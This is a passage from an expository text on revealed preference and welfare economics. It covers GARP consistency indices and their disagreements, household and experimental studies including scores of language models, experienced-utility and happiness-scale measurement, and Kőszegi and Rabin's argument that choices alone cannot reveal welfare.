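One way to do this is to limit how quickly people tire of a good. Suppose each person's utility is a sum of separate terms for each good, and consuming 1% more of a good never lowers the value of an extra unit by more than 1%. Toda and Walsh report that a price rise for one good then always increases demand for the others, which guarantees a unique equilibrium. The fruit economy far exceeds this limit. For the banana lover with 14 bananas, 1% more lowers the value of an extra banana by 14%. If we replace u(x) with the logarithm of x, which stays within the limit, the only equilibrium price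 is 1.

Werner Hildenbrand looked instead at how consumers differ from one another. Some people may buy more of a good when its price rises, but if consumers' characteristics are spread out in the right way, such differences can cancel out and market demand still slopes downward. Brown considers the work original because it shows that market demand can be well behaved even when individual demand is not.

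Both approaches recover useful results by adding assumptions about tastes and incomes that do not follow from rationality. Whether real populations satisfy these assumptions is an empirical question.

### Observing individual incomes

Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, kept the assumptions about people weak but relied on better data. They supposed that an economist observes prices, total endowments and each person's income on several occasions, but not individual consumption.

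To see why incomes help, imagine that Ana and Ben trade on two days:

- On Monday, apples cost €1 and bananas €2, and together they consume 20 apples and 40 bananas.
- On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and they consume 40 apples and 20 bananas.

These are the purchases of the inconsistent shopper from Afriat's theorem, multiplied by 20, so one consumer could not have made them. Two could. Suppose that Ana and Ben each had €50 a day:

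| Day | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 apples, 15 bananas | 25 bananas |
| Tuesday | 25 apples | 15 apples, 20 bananas |

Ana could have afforded her Tuesday basket on Monday, but her Monday basket would have cost €55 on Tuesday. Ben could have afforded his Monday basket on Tuesday, but his Tuesday basket would have cost €55 on Monday. Neither violates GARP.

Now suppose we learn that Ana had €98 each day and Ben only €2. Ben can have taken at most two apples or one banana on Monday, so Ana must have consumed nearly everything, and the same is true on Tuesday. However they divided the fruit, her Tuesday basket would have cost her at most €79 on Monday, and her Monday basket at most €79 on Tuesday. Ana therefore violates GARP, and we can reject utility maximization without observing her individual consumption.

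If the incomes are unknown, we can always assume they are equal, and the data fit. Knowing the incomes removes that freedom. The construction behind the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem allows the same freedom on a larger scale, because we can choose whatever consumers are needed to produce a given total demand.

Brown and Matzkin turned this reasoning into a general test. For each person they write down the Afriat inequalities and a budget equation, and for each occasion they require that individual consumption adds up to the total. Linear programming could solve Afriat's inequalities because the baskets were known, but it no longer works here because the unknown λs multiply baskets that are also unknown. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, a result in mathematical logic, still guarantees that one can eliminate the unknowns in a finite number of steps, leaving conditions on the data alone.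 In a simple case from school algebra, if a is not zero, the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0, a condition that does not contain x.

Elimination can take impractically long when there are many observations. Brown and Matzkin derived explicit conditions for two observations. In a longer record, every pair of observations can meet these conditions even though the record as a whole is inconsistent with the theory, just as a shopper's choices can satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference but violate the strong one.

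Even these data cannot show that a market is unstable, although the theory does not guarantee stability. Brown and Shannon's *Uniqueness, Stability, and Comparative Statics in Rationalizable Walrasian Markets* (1997) shows that if a finite record of prices, incomes and total consumption fits an economy with smooth preferences, it also fits one in which every observed equilibrium is stable against small disturbances.

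### Adding people up and understanding one person

Chiappori and colleagues took the argument for individual data further. They pointed out that nobody can observe the whole excess demand function, because trade happens at equilibrium, where excess demand is zero. An economist might, however, observe how equilibrium prices change when people's endowments change. If the economist knows each person's endowment, utility maximization restricts those changes tightly, and in most cases the prices even identify everyone's preferences. In the extreme case where everyone but Ana owned almost nothing, the prices that cleared the market would be those at which she was content to keep what she had, and so would reflect her preferences.

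If the economist knows only total endowments, the restrictions disappear once there are at least as many people as goods. With one person they remain, because the total is that person's own consumption. The result is therefore less useful for macroeconomics, where the data to be explained are often totals. But it shows that the theory loses its content when we add up people whose incomes and tastes we do not know, and that information about those people can restore that content.

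Better data on incomes would not, however, remove the ambiguity about a single person. The shoppers with utilities a + b and a² + b² could still make identical purchases. Chiappori and colleagues can identify preferences partly because they assume that nobody dislikes mixtures, which excludes the second shopper.

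## Measuring how inconsistent choices are (1973–2026)

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and people with long records of choices often fail it. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) applied it to an experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets, and only 20 passed. Some of the other 134 may have made one mistake worth a few cents, while others may have chosen almost at random. Since 1973 economists have devised several indices to tell such people apart.

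### Scoring the inconsistent shopper

The fruit shopper who bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive is a convenient test case. On each of the two days, the shopper spent €5 on a basket when the basket bought on the other day would have cost €4.

The critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in 1973, relaxes GARP by ignoring small savings. For a number e between 0 and 1, the chosen basket xₜ counts as revealed preferred to x only if pₜ·x ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and as strictly revealed preferred only if pₜ·x < e pₜ·xₜ. With e = 0.9, the chosen basket is revealed preferred only to baskets that cost at most 90% of what the consumer spent. The index is the highest e at which no revealed-preference cycle contains a strict step, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one.

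If e is above 0.8, €4 is less than e × €5 on both days, and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, both comparisons become ties, which do not violate GARP, so the shopper's index is 0.8, compared with 1 for a consistent consumer.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the shortfall from 1 as overspending. If Monday's basket is at least as good as Tuesday's, the shopper paid €5 on Tuesday when €4 would have bought something at least as good. If Tuesday's basket is at least as good as Monday's, the shopper overpaid on Monday instead. So whatever the shopper's tastes, they wasted 20% of the money they spent on at least one of the two days.

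Varian suggested in 1990 that e could differ between purchases, so that one inconsistent day doesn't lower e for the others. In this example, setting Tuesday's e just below 0.8 removes the violation, and Monday's can stay at 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines Varian's index as the highest average e that removes all violations, which is 0.9 for this shopper.

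In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed an index that counts purchases instead of money. It is the largest share of purchases that together satisfy GARP. If two days' purchases violate GARP together, dropping either day leaves one purchase that satisfies it, so the index is one half. The index counts a one-cent mistake as much as a ruinous one. It is also NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast for every long record.

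Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) introduced the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who buys each of the shopper's two baskets at the other day's prices, for €4, and sells it to the shopper for €5. The trader earns €2 in total and the shopper spends €10, so the index is 2/10, or 20%. For a longer cycle, the index is the sum of pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) over all the purchases in the cycle, divided by the shopper's total spending on them.

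### When the indices disagree

A shopper buys four apples on Monday, when apples and bananas cost €1 each. On Tuesday apples still cost €1 but bananas cost €9, and the shopper buys four bananas for €36. Monday's choice implies that four apples are at least as good to the shopper as four bananas. Tuesday's choice implies that the bananas are strictly better, since four apples would have cost only €4.

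| Index | Buys more of the dearer fruit | Buys four apples, then four bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.8 | 1 |
| Varian (average) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Houtman–Maks | ½ | ½ |
| Money pump | 20% | 80% |

The new shopper violates GARP but gets a perfect Afriat score. The two baskets cost the same on Monday, so even e = 0.999 removes Monday's comparison and breaks the cycle. The imaginary trader still earns €32 of the €40. Echenique and colleagues constructed a similar example to criticize Afriat's index for breaking a cycle at its weakest link, regardless of how large the other links are. Echenique criticized common interpretations of the index again in 2021, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends money pump measures to anyone who shares those concerns.

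Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index. If four bananas really are the better basket, the shopper's only error was to take the apples on Monday, when the bananas would have cost no less. The smallest amount of overspending that can explain the two purchases is therefore zero. On this reading, the index measures how well the best available utility functions fit the choices. This is a fair account, but it means the index gives only a lower bound on overspending. Someone whose true tastes differ from the best-fitting ones may waste much more, so a higher score need not mean a more rational person.

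Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, add that some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. If bananas had cost any more than €1 on Monday, four of them would have been unaffordable, and the record would satisfy GARP. An index that gives nearly equal scores to nearly equal records must therefore also give a perfect score at €1, where GARP fails. The Houtman–Maks and money pump indices avoid this error because their scores jump at that price. Andrews shows that the problem almost never arises in an experiment that draws prices at random from a continuous range, because exact ties have probability zero.

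A record that fails the test can still give information about welfare. Lanier and Quah call one basket robustly preferred to another if every utility function that fits well enough ranks it at least as high. For the first shopper, the best-fitting functions rank the two baskets equally, and functions that fit almost as well can rank either one higher. But three apples cost only €3 on Monday, so every function that fits with less than 25% overspending ranks Monday's basket at least as high as three apples.

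### Tests that random shoppers pass

A perfect score means little if the budgets made it hard to score lower, as when spending grows while prices stay the same. In 1987, Stephen Bronars suggested calculating how often a person choosing at random from the same budgets would fail the consistency test.

For the two fruit budgets, suppose a shopper divides the €5 between apples and bananas at random each day, with every division equally likely. The two purchases conflict only if the shopper spends a third or less on the cheaper fruit on both days. The chance of that is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, so eight out of nine random shoppers would pass.

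Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, combined the two considerations in one number, r − a, where r is the share of people who pass and a is the share of all possible data that would pass. The economist Reinhard Selten had developed this measure for theories that predict a set of outcomes. If 95% of real shoppers passed the two-day fruit test, the theory would score 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80% passed, its score would be negative, and we would do better to predict that people choose at random. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how we judge the theory's performance.

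Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe an index that measures how close a consistent consumer came to failing, by giving the change in budgets needed to produce a violation. The consistent fruit shopper, who bought more of the cheaper fruit, spent €5 each day when the other basket cost €7. The budgets would have to be 40% larger for those purchases to conflict.

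All of this depends on what we assume irrational behavior looks like. Random shoppers are a convenient benchmark, but their choices can look surprisingly rational. If a shopper spends a random share of the budget on apples and the price of apples doubles, the same share buys half as many, so on average the shopper buys less of a good when its price rises.

### Grocery baskets

Echenique and colleagues tested GARP on the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods. Even 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they checked only those with up to four purchases. (A comment by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, later showed that the average and median money pump are computationally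 hard to find.)

They found violations in 396 households, or 80%. All but one of these violated the weak axiom, which compares purchases in pairs. But the typical money pump was only about 6% of spending, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on food.

Errors in the price data might explain violations of this size. The data recorded shelf prices, but some customers paid less because they had coupons. When Echenique and colleagues assumed price errors as variable as the coupon discounts, they could not reject rationality for any of the violations. They had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size to reject it for about 5% of them. The violations are therefore small enough to be price errors, but the test leans towards accepting rationality, as they acknowledge, so it does not show that the violations are errors.

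When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP, about a hundredth of the number of real households that did. By Bronars' standard the test had almost no power, yet most of the real households failed it. They conclude that random choice is the wrong alternative to test against, although they know of no agreed replacement.

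### The Dutch panel

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each had a 50% chance. The computer varied how many points the budget would buy in each account, up to 100. At the end it picked one of the 25 rounds at random and paid €0.25 a point.

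The average Afriat index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's violations. An earlier laboratory version with 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though its 50 budgets made it harder to pass. In the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found lower scores among people with low incomes (by 3.3 percentage points), people with less education (2.6), women (2.4) and older people (5.1). Echenique and colleagues also found larger violations among older, poorer and less educated households.

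Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. They found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their finances had a consistency score one standard deviation higher. Controlling for income from earlier years as well barely changed the estimate.

I find it remarkable that choices in a game with at most €25 at stake predict anything about a household's savings. Choi and colleagues take the link as evidence of a general ability to make decisions. That seems plausible to me, but the main estimate is a correlation across 517 households, so it can't show whether more consistent choices made anyone richer.

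### What a score leaves open

In this experiment a person can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. Someone who always puts everything into the blue account maximizes a utility function that counts only blue points, so their Afriat index is 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay. If the budget buys either 60 blue points or 100 red ones, this person chooses an even chance of 60 points over an even chance of 100, which dominates it.

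Choi and colleagues detected such choices by adding a mirror image of each person's data, with the two accounts swapped. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, a sensible person should be willing to make the mirrored choices too. The mirror image of the blue choice is to take 60 red points when the budget would buy 100 blue ones. Each of these two choices would have cost only 60% of the other's budget, so the index for the pair falls from 1 to 0.6. Across the sample, adding the mirrored data lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

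A perfect score also doesn't rule out waste over time. Polisson and Quah give the example of a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost €1, and two of each when both cost €2. The purchases satisfy GARP and cost €10 in total. Buying the larger bundle at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices would have cost €6. The consumer may have wasted €4, or may have wanted the larger bundle for a holiday meal.

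Low scores are just as hard to interpret. The fruit shopper with an index of 0.8 might have misread the price labels, or the shopper's taste might have changed overnight. The shopper might also be a couple, with Ana, who likes bananas, shopping on Monday and Ben, who likes apples, shopping on Tuesday. In that case neither of them made a mistake, and the economist was wrong to look for a single utility function.

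*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making? (2026)* argues for describing violations as wasted money because prices and purchases are observable and changes in preference are not. That is a good reason to report the waste, but it doesn't make changes in taste any less likely. Echenique and colleagues looked for one such change. If people's taste for ice cream varied with the seasons, money pumps should have been larger in comparisons between summer and winter. They were 1.52% of spending in those comparisons, but 2.16% between winter and spring, even though neither season has an ice cream peak.

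### Scoring language models

Researchers have since given the same budget problems to large language models. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, make choices about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100 simulations of each of four models making choices about risk, and another 100 of each making choices about sharing. GPT and DeepSeek were the most consistent. Qwen was more consistent than human subjects on sharing, and Llama was less consistent than they were on risk. All four were more consistent than simulated random choice.

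These scores are easy to overrate. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A program that always spent half the money on each good would also score 1, even though it weighed nothing. The scores can also depend on the prompt. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent.

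Andrews proposes using the index's shortfall from 1 as a penalty when training models, but stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. Aguiar and Kashaev doubt that the index is stable enough for this, citing evidence from 2022 that it is highly sensitive to how researchers design the measurement. Instead, they generated 50,000 artificial shoppers who satisfied GARP, trained a forecasting model on them, and used it to predict the choices of the 154 people in the experiment. The model's errors fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5 to 15, even though 134 of those people had violated GARP.

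## Happiness and experience as measures of welfare (1993–2026)

A shopper with a perfect consistency score may still be buying things that make them miserable. An economist could check by asking how the shopper feels rather than relying on the purchases. In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several coauthors argued for a version of this approach.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters have the same decision utility, which is the weight an outcome carries in his choices, but very different experienced utility, which is the pleasure or pain he feels.

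Economists ignored experienced utility for two reasons. They thought that nobody could observe feelings, and that people who want to be happy will choose whatever makes them happy, so their choices already show what does. Kahneman and his coauthors reply to the first point that psychologists routinely measure how loud a noise seems or how warm a hand feels. These experiences are private too, but people's reports of them vary regularly with the physical stimulus, and in similar ways from person to person. Experiments answered the second point by showing that people with normal memories chose more pain over less.

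### Adding up the moments

The proposal starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over an experience. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been.

The economist Francis Edgeworth had described such a sum in 1881. He imagined an instrument that continuously records a person's pleasure as a curve, so that the area under the curve gives the quantity of happiness. Kahneman and colleagues derive the sum from three assumptions:

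1. Adding a stretch of neutral experience, neither good nor bad, does not change total utility.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers total utility.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has higher total utility raises the total utility of the whole.

Write u(t) for instant utility at time t. The assumptions hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

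where v is some function that never decreases and v(0) = 0. The function v is there because the theory requires only that people can rank their moments and recognize a neutral one. If differences between ratings are meaningful as well, a slightly different set of assumptions lets us drop v and add up the ratings themselves. Ten minutes at −2 and five minutes at −6 then come to −50, in whichever order they occur.

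The third assumption can hold even when one activity affects how pleasant the next one is, because the theory adds up feelings rather than activities. For example, a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. If tennis makes the walk less pleasant, the ratings during the walk will already be lower.

The sum also gives early and late moments equal weight. If the benefits in Read and van Leeuwen's snack model were felt pleasure, taking the chocolate would be a mistake, however much the worker cared about the present. Kahneman and his coauthors defend equal weighting because a person discounts from the date of the decision, while a whole experience can be assessed without reference to any particular date. Someone who thinks people may decide for themselves how much the present matters relative to the future need not accept this defense.

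### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the long trial first. During both trials, all the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They then chose which trial to repeat, although the experimenters never ran the third trial.

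The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, but 22 of the 32 students chose it. Discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute for 21 students, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no improvement, only five chose it. When the experiment was repeated without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

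Kahneman and his coauthors explain this with the peak–end rule, under which people judge a past experience by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. If we take 8.5 as the worst moment of both trials, this average for the 21 students was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. But their total discomfort was higher in the long trial, because the extra 30 seconds at about 6.5 added nearly 200 point-seconds.

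Duration had little effect on the choice, even though most students knew which trial had lasted longer. One of them compared the two durations and muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

The students probably wanted less pain and picked the wrong trial. None of them described the warming water as pleasant, and they all pulled their hands out as soon as they could. They felt more relief after the short trial, so relief wasn't their reason for choosing the long one. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and his coauthors also found that people who compare descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always pick the short one. The inference that the students made a mistake still relies on a view about what they were trying to achieve, because their choices alone would also fit a preference for experiences that end well.

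The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. In a Toronto hospital, patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, reported their pain every minute. Their later ratings of total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak–end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. In a second study, doctors randomly selected half of 682 patients and left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the examination itself. As the peak–end rule predicts, the patients with the longer procedure remembered it as less bad than the other patients did.

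Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found the same neglect of duration with short film clips, some pleasant and some disgusting. But all these experiences were brief, and the people undergoing them could only wait. Kahneman and colleagues call the results illustrative for that reason, and the results are weak evidence that people remember a job or a marriage by its worst day and its last day.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happy?

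The students in cold water may have chosen badly because their memories were inaccurate. To find out whether people are aiming at happiness at all, we have to compare their choices with what they expect to feel. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, presented hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep and one that pays $140,000 and allows 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

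On average the two answers agreed 83% of the time, and expected happiness predicted choices far better than anything else the survey measured. But the disagreements were lopsided. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 23% of the Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness would choose higher pay despite expecting to be happier with more sleep, while only 1% would do the reverse. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, more people chose that option than expected it to make them happier. Among people with the same expectations about their own happiness, choices also depended on sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

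As a check, the students also chose between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment should matter. Only 5% of the answers conflicted.

People who answer both questions may try to sound consistent, so some of the Denver patients answered only one. Of those asked about satisfaction, 34% favored the higher-paid job, compared with 44% of those asked what they would choose. The other scenarios in this group showed essentially no gap, but there were fewer answers to compare, so a real gap could easily be missed.

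Imaginary choices have no consequences, so the same team studied a real one. Graduating American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a central system then matches them to hospitals in a way that rewards honest rankings. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin 2014) surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings. The students rated their top four programs on nine features, such as prestige and social life, and said how happy and satisfied they expected to be at each.

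We can use these answers to estimate how much each feature counts. If two programs differ only by 20 points of prestige on a 100-point scale, the estimates from the students' rankings imply a 62% chance that a student prefers the more prestigious one. The estimates from expected happiness during the training imply a 50% chance, so prestige makes no difference.

Trade-offs between features also differ. In the rankings, a point of prestige is worth about 1.6 points of social life (coefficients of 2.5 and 1.6). In expected life satisfaction, it is worth about a quarter of a point of social life (0.7 and 2.7). Across the nine features, the median gap from the weights implied by choice is 99% for happiness, 73% for life satisfaction, and 63% for a question asking students to place their life on a ladder from worst to best.

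An index of expected happiness in four periods, together covering the rest of the student's life, still had a median gap of 87%, so a willingness to accept a few hard years for a happier career does not explain the gap. A failure to foresee their feelings cannot explain it either, because the students had thought about the decision for months and stated their expectations at almost the moment they made it. They seem to have wanted things besides happiness. Even so, ranking two programs by happiness often gave the same result as ranking them by choice. A program that is ahead on most features will rank higher under many different weightings of those features.

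### Reversing a ranking by rescaling

Happiness surveys have an identification problem of their own. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, start from the fact that people usually answer in ordered categories, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Suppose two towns answer as follows:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 70% | 20% |
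| Town B | 30% | 40% | 30% |

If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, Town A is happier on average (1.1 to 1.0), but if we score them 0, 1 and 4, Town B is happier (1.6 to 1.5). Both scorings keep the answers in the same order, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either.

We also know nothing about differences within a category. Everyone in Town A who is "pretty happy" might be barely so, while those in Town B are close to "very happy". We could rank A above B on every scale only if nobody in A gave the lowest answer, nobody in B gave the highest, and at least as many people gave the highest answer in A as gave the middle answer in B. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known topics in happiness research, and the data never met all three conditions.

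Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. If we place the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1, the towns' answers then imply a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.22 in Town A, and a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.91 in Town B. But we could relabel every level of happiness h as exp(ch), for some positive number c, without changing who is happier than whom. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the empirical companion to their article, give the new average for a group with mean μ and variance σ²:

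exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

A larger variance now raises the average, because the relabeling stretches the top of the scale. The ranking of two groups flips when c passes 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²), which is about 0.30 for the two towns. At c = 0.5, Town B leads 1.44 to 1.39. If the two variances were equal, no order-preserving relabeling could reverse the ranking, but Bond and Lang reject equal variances in every case they consider.

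The result of the cold-water experiment holds whatever the function v is, because the long trial only added pain and so has the lower total utility. The choice of v does matter when comparing a short severe pain with a long mild one, since it determines how many minutes of the mild pain are as bad as one minute of the severe pain.

### How far can the scale bend?

A defender of happiness research can reply that some rescalings are too extreme to believe. Bond and Lang use American incomes as a reference point. A few people earn so much that the average income is at the 74th percentile. With c = 0.5, average happiness in Town B is only at about the 59th percentile of the town, so the reversal needs much less skew than incomes have.

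Some findings are easier to reverse than others. Using European surveys and assuming that happiness is normally distributed, Bond and Lang estimate that a percentage point of unemployment lowers national happiness 1.73 times as much as a point of inflation. With a mild skew (c = 0.375), the two are equally bad. The finding that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer is harder to reverse. It becomes a clear positive relationship only if happiness has a long tail of very unhappy people and is more skewed than income. Country rankings can change completely. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries when the top of the scale is stretched and last when the bottom is.

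Choosing a scale can also mean choosing whose happiness counts most. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the bottom of the scale is equivalent to giving more weight to the least happy people. Unemployment then looks worse, perhaps because the people it hurts are in that group. If so, part of the disagreement is ethical, and better measurement would not settle that part.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, look for the missing information in response times. A very happy person should say "happy" faster than someone close to the boundary. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, they followed each of seven questions with a second that asked for a finer answer. People who gave the more extreme answer to the second question had, on average, answered the first one faster. This held in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

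When everyone answers either "happy" or "unhappy", group A is happier than group B on any scale if, at every time limit, at least as large a share of A as of B has said "happy" and no larger a share has said "unhappy". This condition fails if 70% of A and 60% of B eventually say "happy", but only 20% of A and 30% of B do so within two seconds. Group B then seems to have more very happy people.

In the survey, Liu and Netzer could confidently rank group averages in every comparison of satisfaction with work and with social life, but only in some comparisons of overall happiness. The method never worked when respondents had three answers to choose from, because a quick middle answer doesn't show whether someone is nearer the top or the bottom of the middle category. The method also assumes that the groups mean the same thing by "happy".

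Bond and Lang tested a version of that assumption wherever the data allowed and rejected it each time, though their test assumes a bell curve or a rescaling of one. One common correction is to have everyone rate the same imaginary person as well as themselves. If Ana and Ben both rate their own lives 7, but Ana gives the imaginary person 6 and Ben gives 8, Ana is probably better off than Ben. This works only if both picture the same life and judge it as they judge their own. The correction helps compare Ana's 7 with Ben's, but it can't show whether the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

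Response times may help reveal such steps. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024, revised 2025) characterizes what response times can reveal about a hidden quantity such as happiness. It applies the method to the belief that extra income adds less happiness the richer a person is, which Benkert and colleagues describe as widely accepted but never established empirically. Ordinary survey answers could hardly establish it, because stretching the top of the scale can turn shrinking gains in happiness into growing ones.

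### Feelings, life satisfaction and fulfilled preferences

Even a perfect measure of happiness would not settle whether welfare consists in happiness. Suppose a medical student chooses a prestigious hospital, correctly expecting that it will give her the career she wants but leave her less happy for the rest of her life than she would have been elsewhere. She chose badly if welfare is how a life feels, as Bentham thought, but well if it is the fulfillment of her preferences. If welfare is satisfaction with life as a whole, the answer depends on how she judges her life in retrospect.

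The best-known argument against Bentham's view is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could make you completely happy for the rest of your life, without your ever knowing that the experiences were not real. Many people would refuse to use it, which suggests that they care about more than how they feel. A defender of Bentham can reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike drastic change. The defender can also accept that people want things other than happiness but deny that getting them makes anyone better off. This second reply also applies to the survey respondents who cared about purpose and status, so the surveys can't refute Bentham either.

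The preference view has trouble with the man and his toasters, since he is indifferent between them even though one hurts him. Its defenders usually answer that his welfare depends on what he would prefer if he knew the facts. That seems right, but then his actual choices are no longer good evidence of his welfare, and someone has to work out what he would have wanted. The view also has trouble with wishes that come true only after the person dies. In one scenario, Benjamin and his coauthors offer a life of sacrifice followed by fame after death. The fame would fulfill the person's wish, but it is hard to see how it could benefit someone who is dead.

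Life satisfaction questions ask people to judge their own lives, and in the hospital study the answers came closer to the students' choices than happiness did. But these judgments depend on what people compare their lives with. Sen has long objected that people in lasting hardship may learn to expect little and report that they are content.

Kahneman and colleagues intend total utility for cases where a separate value judgment has already made experience the right standard, and they do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. A painful medical procedure is a plausible case, and a choice of career is much less so. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) sees serious conceptual difficulties both in measuring well-being directly and in inferring it from choices, and defines welfare in terms of choice itself. Kőszegi and Rabin would instead combine happiness reports with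 choices, because they think choices alone cannot reveal what makes people better off.

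## Kőszegi and Rabin's argument that choices alone cannot reveal welfare (2006–2024)

Kőszegi and Rabin show that a person's choices are consistent with any claim about which situation is best for her, even if she never makes a mistake and we have unlimited data on what she chooses. This is because people may care about the menu itself as well as what they take from it, like the office worker who is happiest eating an apple with no candy in sight. Economists who distrust happiness surveys therefore cannot replace them with more data on choices.

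### Why any menu could be the best one

Write h(x|X) for how well off a person is when she takes option x from menu X. A rational person takes the option with the highest h(x|X), so her choice compares options on the same menu. Economists who want to judge a policy that changes the menu need to compare her well-being across menus. Suppose two workers have these levels of well-being:

| | First worker | Second worker |
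|---|---|---|
| Eats candy when both snacks are available | 6 | 6 |
| Eats the apple when both are available | 5 | 5 |
| Eats the apple when it is the only snack | 5 | 8 |

Both workers choose the candy when it is available and the apple when it is not. But taking away the candy would hurt the first worker and help the second.

The general proof works the same way. For any h that fits a person's choices, we can add the same number to the well-being she gets from every option on one menu. Her choices stay the same because those options keep their order. If the number is large enough, that menu becomes the best situation she could be in. Kőszegi and Rabin call the result trivial.

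Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that h(x|X) is the same for every menu that contains x. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often reasonable, but they stress that it is an assumption about psychology. Inconsistent choices can show that a person is either irrational or affected by the menu, but consistent choices cannot rule this out, since the second worker's choices are as consistent as the first's.

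### Cake and death

Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example is a person whose utility satisfies

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

The second inequality implies that she chooses cake over a painful death whenever she can, and the first implies that she is better off when death is unavoidable. We can safely assume that nobody has these preferences, but we know this from common sense about death, and her choice of cake provides no evidence for it.

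If she cares about which final outcomes she could have reached, we cannot find this out by letting her choose between the menus {death} and {cake, death}. While she is choosing between the menus, she can still reach both cake and death. Picking {death} is then another way of turning down the cake, which gives her the lowest of the three utilities, so she picks {cake, death} and eats the cake. She would like someone else to take the cake away, but she cannot bring that about by any choice of her own.

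### Choosing menus to avoid temptation

Some economists do infer welfare from choices between menus. The best-known model comes from Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*. A person first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. If she takes x, her utility is

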